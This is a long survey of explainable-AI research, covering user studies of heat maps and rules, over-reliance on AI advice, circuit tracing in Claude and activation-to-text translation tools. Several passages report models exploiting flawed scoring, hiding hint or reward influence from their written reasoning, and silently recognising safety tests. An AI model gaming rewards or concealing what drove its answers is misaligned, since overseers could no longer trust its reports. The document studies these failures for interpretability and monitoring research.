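The improvement with Grad-CAM on the huskies and wolves is the best result for heat maps in any of these experiments. It can't be due to extra attention alone, because people who studied a map made without the model did no better than people who had no map. The gains on the leaves were smaller, but they were significant for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. None of the six methods helped on the foxes.

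Colin and colleagues think this is because a heat map shows which part of an image influenced the prediction, but not which property of that part mattered. If the map highlights snow, the viewer can guess that the model relies on the presence of snow, but if it highlights a fox's ears, the viewer still doesn't know whether their length, shape or colour matters. Their finding that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike supports this explanation. It is plausible, but the study used only three tasks, and some other difference between them could be responsible.

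They also found that scores on the deletion test, the usual measure of faithfulness, did not predict which maps helped people. If anything, the methods that scored best were among the least useful. Highly faithful maps may be too complicated for people to learn from. But deletion tests are a poor measure of faithfulness, so this finding doesn't prove that people learn more from less faithful maps.

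van der Waa and colleagues compared rules with examples. Their participants imagined having diabetes and using a program that advised a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual. One group saw rules, such as that the program advises a lower dose below 10 degrees and would have advised a normal one above 30. Another saw two similar past situations, one in which the same advice had been right and one in which different advice had been. A third group saw no explanations. After 18 practice cases, everyone predicted the program's advice in 30 new ones and picked the factor that had decided each case.

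People who had seen rules were better at picking the deciding factor, but neither rules nor examples made people significantly better at predicting the advice. This partly supports Buijsman's view that a counterfactual helps only when it suggests a good generalization. People learned something from the rules, which stated where the advice changed, but nothing measurable from the pairs of examples, where they had to work this out themselves. However, participants said they found even the rules difficult to apply to new situations, and several wanted to know why a rule held.

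The experiment had only 45 participants, 15 in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement. The program's advice was also fairly intuitive, since even without explanations, people picked the deciding factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

The clearest result is that people who saw rules rated their own understanding higher than people who saw no explanation, but weren't significantly better at predicting the advice. Across all participants, rated understanding and correct predictions were practically uncorrelated (−0.007). A company will therefore learn very little about how well its users understand its model by asking them.

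### Accepting advice, right or wrong

Most people who see an explanation have to make a decision, so the important question for them is whether it helps them decide well. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) examined earlier studies that had found that explanations do help. In every one, the AI alone was more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have improved their results. In a study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI's help 75% and the AI alone 87%.

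A calculation with made-up numbers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 87% of the time, and people follow its advice in 70% of cases, whether or not it is right. They will be right about 65% of the time. If an explanation with no useful content persuades them to follow the advice in 80% of cases, they will be right 72% of the time. With an AI that is right only 40% of the time, the same explanation would lower their accuracy from 46% to 44%.

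Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law-school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw explanations, which for most of the review groups were words highlighted by LIME. To earn a bonus, participants had to be more accurate than they would be by always agreeing with the AI.

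On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when LIME also highlighted the words that supported the answer. The explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on this task or the other two. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, however, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. This pattern is over-reliance, in which people follow advice even when it is mistaken.

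The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw explanations did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on these reviews were easy to spot, so people learned to distrust it. The researchers also highlighted the evidence against the AI's answer whenever its confidence was low. People agreed with it less often in those cases, as intended, but didn't make significantly better decisions overall.

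van der Waa and colleagues found over-reliance with insulin as well. In a second experiment with 45 other people, the program's advice was wrong in a third of the cases, and participants practised with feedback so that they could learn when not to trust it. Both rules and examples made them follow the advice more often, including when it was wrong, and neither significantly improved their decisions. Written explanations seem to have the same effect. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible-sounding explanations without checking their accuracy or logic. Its authors propose showing supporting explanations mainly when a user trusts the AI too little, which would turn the persuasive effect to some use.

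*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles, because a single experiment can miss a small benefit. People given an AI's advice and an explanation did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, a moderate effect. They did better than people given only the advice by just 0.09, so most of the benefit came from the advice. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.09 means the average person with explanations does better than about 54% of people given only the advice.

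This evidence still favours explanations, and some of it is fairly robust. The benefit remained at 0.10 when Haag removed five unusual results. Feature attributions had a significant benefit (0.11), while examples (0.07) and counterfactuals (−0.02) did not. However, the differences between these types could be due to chance. Haag also cites a medical-imaging study in which simple "why" explanations took less effort and led to better performance than more elaborate ones.

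However, the benefit was largest in the least reliable studies. It was 0.28 in those at high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns about bias and 0.05 in those at low risk, where it was not statistically significant. The best estimate is therefore that explanations improve the accuracy of decisions very slightly on average. Results vary between tasks, so explanations may help a good deal in some and do harm in others. Haag counted only correct answers in classification tasks, which leaves out other uses of explanations, such as finding a bug or contesting a refusal.

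Showing how confident the AI is may matter more than explaining its answer. Cau and Spano ran controlled studies of loan approval and job screening, comparing explanations of single cases with explanations of the whole model. In both tasks, the AI's confidence was the strongest predictor of how accurate people's decisions were and how much they over-relied on the AI. Bansal and colleagues similarly found that explanations gave participants no significant benefit once they could see the confidence score.

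### How deep the explanations on offer are

Explanations may help so little because most of them are shallow. In the review of 34 XAI systems that Afroogh and colleagues cite, the psychologist Robert Hoffman and colleagues graded explanations on a seven-level scale by how far they help users make sense of the system. Lists of features and saliency images get low grades because they are only clues to how the model works. Deeper explanations answer questions such as how the system works, why it did one thing instead of another, and what it is likely to get wrong. Most of the explanations in the review were at the low end of the scale.

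Hoffman's idea of depth overlaps with Hitchcock and Woodward's, since someone who knows why a system did one thing instead of another can also answer some "what if" questions. The review shows that deep explanations are rare, but it graded explanations and didn't test the people who used them. Experiments would have to show whether deep explanations lead to better predictions and decisions. These explanations might also make overconfidence worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the illusion of understanding could grow when people mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one.

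### Why these results don't show that an explanation is true

An explanation can do well on any of the three measures without describing the model correctly. High ratings are the easiest to get. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, one researcher hand-picked convincing phrases in some of the reviews, without checking whether the model had relied on them. Among people who judged beer reviews with these highlights, 70% found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

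Whether an explanation improves people's decisions also doesn't show whether it is true. The explanations for the law-school questions came from a test-preparation book, or from a researcher who wrote an argument for the answer in the same style, so they had nothing to do with how the neural network had chosen its answer. In the insulin experiment, the researchers had written the program's rules, so the rule explanations were true. Both kinds of explanation led people to accept wrong advice.

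Asking users to predict a model's output comes closest to testing whether an explanation is true, because a false explanation should eventually lead them to a wrong prediction. In the experiment by Colin and colleagues, some of the real heat maps helped users make these predictions, but heat maps made without the model did not. An accurate explanation can still fail this test if people can't use it, as with a printout of all the network's weights.

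A false explanation can also pass a test with users if the test cases are too similar to one another. Suppose a model answers "wolf" whenever the lower half of a picture is bright, but users are told that it looks for snow. If the lower half of every test picture shows either bright snow or dark grass, users who believe the explanation will predict the model's answers perfectly. Revealing the mistake takes a picture that is bright in the lower half but has no snow, such as a husky on a white carpet, which the model would still call a wolf.

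## Evidence from inside language models

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, can write reasons for their answers in ordinary sentences, whereas a credit model or an image classifier needs a separate tool to produce an explanation. Written reasons are easy to follow, so if they were also accurate, nobody would have to choose between a faithful explanation and an understandable one. Researchers can check these reasons against the network's internal activity, and can change that activity to see whether the answer changes.

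### How researchers trace a computation

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Researchers use these activations to look for circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Studying neurons one at a time rarely reveals a circuit, because many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

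Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from their employer, Anthropic. They trained a substitute for the parts of the model that contain its neurons, made of 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to a single concept, such as Texas. The researchers labelled features by reading texts that activated them. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the answer. They then cut the weak connections and grouped related features by hand to produce a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer.

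In one example, Claude was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answered "Austin". In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". A shortcut that skipped the Texas step also contributed.

The diagram describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers tested it by intervening on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". If Claude had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, this swap should not have produced the capital of California. The researchers labelled and grouped the features before they measured the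 effects, so they couldn't adjust the explanation to fit the results.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced a simple sum in the same way. To add 36 and 59, Claude used two paths at once:

- **A rough estimate:** features for numbers of about the right size led to a feature for "roughly 36 plus roughly 60", and then to one for a sum near 92.
- **The last digit:** features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 led to a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, and then to one for a sum ending in 5.

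The estimate and the last digit together determine the answer. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. The estimate can be poor, since it only has to be within five of the correct sum.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had reached 95. Claude wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This is the method schools teach. The part about 6 and 9 resembles what the network did, but the diagram contained no carrying and no separate sum of the tens digits. Lindsey and colleagues think the explanation and the computation differ because Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add as training adjusted its weights to give correct answers.

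There is good evidence that the addition-table feature does what its label suggests. It was also active when Claude predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit of a sum. The evidence that Claude didn't carry the one is weaker, because the diagrams leave out part of the computation, but nothing in the traced part matches Claude's claim that it did.

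### Hints that the written reasoning leaves out

The addition example is a single case. To measure how often a model's written reasoning omits a real cause, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the hint changes the model's answer. If it does, a complete account of the reasoning should mention the hint.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example was (A), and in another, the user suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 kinds of task. The models wrote plausible arguments for their wrong answers, and only one of the 426 explanations that the researchers reviewed mentioned the influence.

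Newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can still omit what influenced the answer. Chen and colleagues tested two of these models in 2025, using hints such as a suggested answer or a solution hidden in the question's formatting. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring gave points for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in most settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

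The problem persists in newer models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. It always gave one until its instructions included a line of code that rewarded even numbers. It then almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. This test is less demanding than the earlier ones because the model wasn't asked to show its reasoning. The researchers also describe the behaviour as brittle.

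Written reasoning may also cover less of what models do. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither finding measures how often models mention hints, but both mean that readers of the text will see less of the computation.

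If a bank used such a model to screen loan applications, a remark about the applicant's accent in a branch manager's notes could change the decision, even if the model's written reasons included only income and debts. Everything in those reasons might be true, but the applicant would still not learn why the bank refused the loan.

### Sarkar's argument that models cannot explain themselves

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that such failures are unavoidable. When a user asks a model to explain an answer, the model runs again and predicts a suitable text, just as it did for the answer. Sarkar holds that the model has no access to the weights, activations or training data that produced the answer, so the new text can't reflect them, "accurately or otherwise". Sarkar calls these texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem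 to describe, but counts LIME and SHAP as real explanations of the mechanism because software calculates them from the model.

Sarkar illustrates the harm with New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases invented by ChatGPT. The lawyers had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and it answered that they were and could be found in legal databases.

The claim about access is too strong. A language model's attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so a model writing an explanation can draw on its internal state from when it gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention experiments in which researchers inserted a concept into a model's activations and the model could sometimes report what it was. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much a model can report. Access doesn't guarantee an accurate report, since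 in the addition example the relevant activity was available and Claude still described the school method.

Sarkar's argument also fits explanations written after the answer better than reasoning written before it. The earlier reasoning is part of the model's input when it generates the answer, so it can help cause that answer. Researchers can test this by editing a step and checking whether the answer changes. The hint experiments show that such reasoning can leave out other causes, but this does not mean it has no connection to the mechanism.

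How a text was produced does not determine whether it is true. Lindsey and colleagues described a patient to Claude who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances and explained that the case looked like preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt didn't mention preeclampsia, but features for it were active before Claude answered. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which would point to a gallbladder problem. In this case, the stated reason matched a real cause of the answer.

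Still, nobody could have known that from the text alone, which supports Sarkar's advice that a chatbot should warn users that it can't explain its own behaviour, and then offer arguments for and against its answer. Users mostly need to know whether an output is right. If a model writes a spreadsheet formula, an explanation of how the formula works is more useful than an account of the network, and the user can check that explanation without knowing how the network works.

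### The case that circuits supply the missing depth

On Woodward's account, an explanation should show how the outcome would have differed under other conditions. Circuits do this better than heat maps. A heat map of the sum would highlight 36 and 59, which explains almost nothing. We can work out from the two paths that changing 59 to 58 would make the last digit 4 and barely affect the estimate, so the answer would be 94. We can also predict the effect of changes inside the network, as with the year of the journal.

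The circuit suggests which mistakes to expect. Someone who forgets to carry the one will answer 85. A network that combines an estimate with a last digit could also answer 105 if, for example, its estimate were as high as 101. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how two explanations can agree on every correct answer and still differ on errors.

The explanation also holds across a wide range of cases, which is what Hitchcock and Woodward mean by depth, whereas a heat map has to be redrawn for each text. Lindsey and colleagues examined the features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They also found the feature for adding 6 and 9 active in a column of business costs and a table of astronomical observations, where Claude had to infer that it should add.

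However, Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured just a small part of the mechanism. The method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it misses computations that work by changing them. When they traced how Claude finds the opposite of "small", one crucial step was missing from the diagram, apparently because it worked this way.

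Some interventions also gave unexpected results. Claude seems to decline questions about people by default unless features for a familiar name suppress that response. Activating the "known answer" features made it invent a sport for Michael Batkin, a made-up person, as predicted. But activating the "unknown name" features did not make it decline to name Michael Jordan's sport. The researchers also had to push features far beyond their normal strength to get some effects, which suggests they had found only part of the circuit.

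Some effects of the interventions are stronger evidence than others. Because of how the researchers held earlier layers fixed, some effects on other features were bound to agree with the diagram, so they gave the most weight to changes in Claude's final answer, such as a change to "Sacramento".

### Several circuits can fit the same behaviour

Suppose that a tiny network has to detect whether exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is on. It has four internal units, each of which is either 0 or 1:

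- u₁ is 1 if at least one input is on
- u₂ is 1 if both are on
- u₃ is 1 if only A is on
- u₄ is 1 if only B is on

The network answers "yes" when the following sum is above ¼:

s = ½(u₁ − u₂) + ½(u₃ + u₄)

If a researcher deletes u₃ and u₄, s is ½ when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, so the remaining circuit still answers correctly in all four cases. The researcher may conclude that the network works by subtracting "both" from "at least one". Another researcher who deletes u₁ and u₂ also finds a circuit that answers correctly in all four cases, and may conclude that the network works by checking for "only A" and "only B".

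Deleting either pair alone from the intact network changes no answers, so each researcher could also wrongly infer that the other pair does nothing. Deleting the pairs separately and then together shows that both contribute. This is easy with four units, but a large language model has too many combinations to test them all.

In a 2025 study of small networks trained on logical functions, Maxime Méloux and colleagues found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, that a single circuit could have several interpretations, and that different algorithms could match the same network's internal activity. Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability, because the evidence doesn't single out one explanation.

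Either circuit is enough to predict the tiny network's answers. But someone who wants to remove a behaviour needs to know which circuit the network uses, or whether it uses both, because cutting one leaves the other intact.

Addition provides a less artificial comparison. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. They proposed that the models add by combining the helices of the two numbers. They didn't study Claude, so their account doesn't contradict the account of how Claude adds. The two might describe similar computations, since height on a staircase can represent a number's rough size and, if a full turn takes ten steps, direction can represent its last digit. But the two descriptions would lead an engineer to look for different things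 in the network.

### Plausible features in untrained networks

Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it didn't correct for the huge number of comparisons it made. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. It lists feature attribution, feature-finding tools and even some causal analyses among the methods that have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

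A 2025 study by Heap and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders, feature-finding tools that, like the substitute for Claude, rewrite a network's activations in terms of many features that are rarely active. When applied to language models with random weights, the tools produced features that an automated test rated about as interpretable as those from trained models. The random models hadn't learned any concepts from text. The apparent concepts probably come from the input text itself, since similar inputs produce similar activations even in a random network.

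This weakens the evidence from labels much more than the evidence from interventions. A feature that is active on texts about Texas may be interpretable in both trained and random networks. But a random network doesn't output "Austin", so swapping features can't change its output from "Austin" to "Sacramento". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* adds that researchers usually judge a label by how well it predicts when the feature is active. A label that describes something that merely accompanies the feature's real trigger can pass that test and then fail on new data.

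Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would report its uncertainty and test it against other hypotheses about the computation, including the possibility that the method would find a similar explanation in a random network.

Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic. It proposes that researchers can now understand most neurons directly, even in models with trillions of parameters. The belief that networks mix unrelated concepts in each neuron came partly from InceptionV1, an early image classifier whose last layer seemed unintelligible. Cammarata finds that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. If this holds for language models, researchers could study them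 directly instead of through a substitute, which would remove one source of error. The problem of identifiability would remain, because it arises even in the four-unit network, where every unit is easy to interpret.

In a 2025 paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose that a good explanation in this field must be about the model itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, trace the causal steps from input to output, and make claims that a test could refute. The Dallas explanation meets these criteria reasonably well, at least for the steps the researchers tested. A feature label based only on example texts does not trace any causal steps.

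A companion paper adds virtues from the philosophy of science, such as simplicity, for comparing explanations that meet these conditions. Simplicity is a reasonable way to choose between explanations that fit equally well, but it can mislead. In the four-unit network, each of the simpler explanations describes only half of what the network does.

### Translating activations into text

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining the mechanisms of neural networks, which has proved difficult. The team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey reports more progress in translating internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such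 tools to monitor its models, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed one of these tools, the natural language autoencoder. It consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. One copy receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The other copy reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction, which the researchers measure as the fraction of variance explained:

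FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A value of 0 means the descriptions don't help, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The two copies first learned to work with ordinary summaries of the text, which gave a value of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training on three Claude models raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can score well without being true. Suppose the first copy wrote "the user is French" whenever the activation represented a Russian user, and "the user is Russian" whenever it represented a French one. If the second copy learned the same swap, it could reconstruct every activation perfectly from false descriptions. Starting from real summaries and penalizing drift from their style make such a code unlikely, but the score does not rule it out. The main objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders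 Identify Without Explaining* is that reconstruction shows that a text identifies an activation, much as a shelf number identifies a book, but not that it correctly describes what the activation does.

Experiments with a related technique support the distinction. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compared two ways of editing a model's internal state to imitate the effect of a changed prompt. Edits trained to reproduce the activations matched them more closely than edits trained to match the output, but on one model they recovered only 20.4% of the intended effect on the output, compared with 47.8%.

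### How accurate the translations are

The easiest claims to check are those about the model's input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that translations contained false claims about this text at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same throughout training. Many errors were close to correct. For example, the translation for a text about Korean historical records included the name of a specific chronicle that wasn't in the text. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

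The reconstruction score does little to help identify the false claims. Deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also questions what a score for a whole description indicates about each claim in it.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that penalising false claims throughout training reduced their number but made the translations vague. A short period of this training at the end worked better. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead changed the reconstruction task in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. Their second copy of the model predicts the whole range of activations that would fit a description, rather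 than a single best guess. This slowed the growth of unsupported claims in three families of models.

Claims about the model's own reasoning matter more and are harder to check, so researchers again use interventions. Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, the translation suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the references to a rabbit in the translation with references to a mouse, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's internal state. Claude then ended the couplet in line with the edit about half the time. In the experiment with odd and even numbers, changing "reward" to "penalty" in the translation made Claude give odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't name a number, so it can't have worked just by inserting the answer.

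These results show that the translations capture something that affects the output, but they don't show exactly what. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the edit in the second result as changing what the model believes about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that the edit would have the same effect if the activation instead represented the instructions or a tendency to answer in a certain way.

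The same uncertainty affects a more important use of translations, detecting whether a model recognises a safety test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, translations suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised the test in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those 10 it never wrote that it did. Translations also flagged two ordinary coding conversations (4%), both of which were about designing evaluations. Making the test prompts more realistic reduced the signs of recognition or left them unchanged. But the activation might represent a prompt's artificial style rather than the model's conclusion that it is a test.

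Researchers have also used translations to trace behaviour to training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The translations referred to Russian well before the answer began, and before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers therefore suspected, and then found, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. For a developer, this is a deeper explanation than a list of highlighted words, because it identifies the data that need correcting. Retraining without those examples would show conclusively whether they caused the behaviour.

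Some of the success may come from information that is already in the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks used to evaluate these tools, descriptions of activations added nothing to what a language model could infer from the original input. Bazzani and Mossing found tasks on which such descriptions do help. A small model, Qwen3-8B, was better at inferring a blogger's age, the period of a book or a writer's native language from translations of its own activations than from the text itself. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did even better from the text alone, so the advantage depends on the model.

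Bazzani and Mossing also used translations to investigate the effect of hints. They gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen chose the wrong option, they removed the mark and asked again to find out whether the mark had caused the error. Another model then tried to tell from the translation alone whether Qwen had been misled or would have made the same mistake anyway. Its performance improved during the first 100 rounds of training the translator, but not over the next 400, and none of the attempted improvements to the method clearly helped. One possible reason is that an activation contains little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

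Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found the same limitation in a broader test. They asked a language model to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with the output of three tools that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, than with the conversation alone. The translations often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour. But among the edits that did change the behaviour, the translations described one as causing the other in only 0.6% of cases. A researcher still has to remove a remark from the prompt and run the model again to find out whether it changed the answer.

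## Models built to be explained, and explanations built on causes

Anyone who wants to explain a large language model has to study a network designed for other purposes. A court or bank that needs a risk score may instead be able to use a model simple enough for people to read directly.

### Simple models in place of black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that they should. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 inputs, and its maker keeps the formula secret. Rudin compares it with a model that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. That model predicts an arrest within two years for three groups:

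- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

For everyone else, it predicts no arrest. On the Florida data, its rates of correct and incorrect predictions were similar to those of COMPAS. Short models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

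An explanation fitted to a secret score can also be wrong about which features the score uses. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. Anyone can see that race is not an input to the three rules, but they would still have to check how the rules affect different racial groups.

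But COMPAS is weak evidence against complex models. Rudin herself says that it is not a product of machine learning and that people could interpret it if the company published it. Two other cases are more relevant. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms they tried on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data, and fixing these errors improved the predictions significantly. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition to build a black box that predicts default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well and that one from her team won a prize.

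The winning model was additive. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives the general form:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, g converts it to a suitable scale such as log odds, and each f is a curve for one feature. People can plot the curves and read them one at a time. Linear models and scorecards are special cases, and the two-feature credit model from the earlier sections would be one too if it had no interaction term.

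Rudin suggests a reason why simple models so often keep up. A limited amount of data usually fits many different models almost equally well, and a large set of good models probably includes a simple one. This is a conjecture, and someone still has to find the simple model. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

(share of cases misclassified) + λ · (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so lowers the error by at least one percentage point. Such searches are hard in general, but this one took less than a minute on the Florida data. Interpretable models also take more of analysts' time, and companies that sell predictions could lose income if customers could see the formula. Rudin therefore proposes that governments forbid black boxes in some high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or at least make organisations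 report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

This evidence comes from tables with meaningful columns. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has a large advantage on images, and suggests changing the network instead of replacing it. A prototype network classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow, and adding up the similarities. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they were derived from. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, write that these networks often perform less well and usually require complete retraining. They cite Rudin's paper for this, so the remark is not new evidence of a gap. The burden of proof should fall on whoever wants a black box for tables, but it is less clear how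 much accuracy an interpretable model loses on images.

### How people misread simple models

Haufe and colleagues object that nobody can interpret even a simple model without knowing how its data arose, because a linear model may give a large weight to a suppressor variable. Wilming and colleagues write that such examples refute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret, and they name Rudin among those who hold it.

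Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, extend the objection to curves. In an additive model that predicts deaths from hospital records, Clark and colleagues found three kinds of mismatch between the curves and the data:

- a feature that predicts death by itself, but that the model does not use when it has the others
- a feature that the model uses, although it carries no information about death
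- a feature that is somewhat informative, but that the model uses in the opposite direction

A doctor who reads the last kind of curve as medical knowledge could mistake a warning sign for a protective factor.

One reply draws on Rudin's definition of an explanation as an account of how the model works, not how the world works. The three rules show a defendant exactly which facts led to the prediction, whatever causes crime. The objection therefore matters little to someone using a simple model to check or contest a decision, but much more to someone who wants to learn about the outcome itself. Haufe and colleagues concede that a model with few features leaves fewer to investigate. The power-grid project supports this, because after reading its models the team discovered that it had made false assumptions about how its data arose.

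### Advice from a causal model

A structural causal model is one way to represent knowledge of how data arise. It has one equation for each variable, which calculates that variable from its direct causes and a noise term for everything else. To represent an intervention, we replace one variable's equation with a fixed value and keep the other equations.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use such a model to advise a refused borrower. The applicant earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in savings. The bank approves a loan if salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000, and this applicant has only $200,000 by that formula. An ordinary counterfactual explanation changes one number and holds the other fixed, so it would ask for a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But suppose that people in the applicant's position save 30% of their salary:

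savings = 0.3 × salary + U

The advice then takes three steps:

1. Work out the noise term for this applicant: U = 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Replace the applicant's salary with a new value, s.
3. Recalculate the savings and then the bank's total: s + 5 × (0.3s + 2,500) = 2.5s + 12,500.

The total reaches $225,000 when s is $85,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough.

| Change | Salary | Savings | Bank's total |
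|---|---|---|---|
| none | $75,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 |
| raise, savings held fixed | $85,000 | $25,000 | $210,000 |
| raise, savings follow | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 |
| $5,000 added to savings | $75,000 | $30,000 | $225,000 |

Karimi and colleagues look for the set of interventions that changes the decision with the least effort. Someone has to specify how much effort each intervention takes, because one applicant may find it easier to get a raise and another to save $5,000.

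In this example, the ordinary counterfactual overstates the raise needed. In other cases, following one can fail completely. Suppose rice farmers follow a counterfactual and move their paddy uphill for a better yield. Higher ground is also colder, by about 1°C for every 100 metres, so the predicted yield may not improve. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to work only if the changed features do not affect any others.

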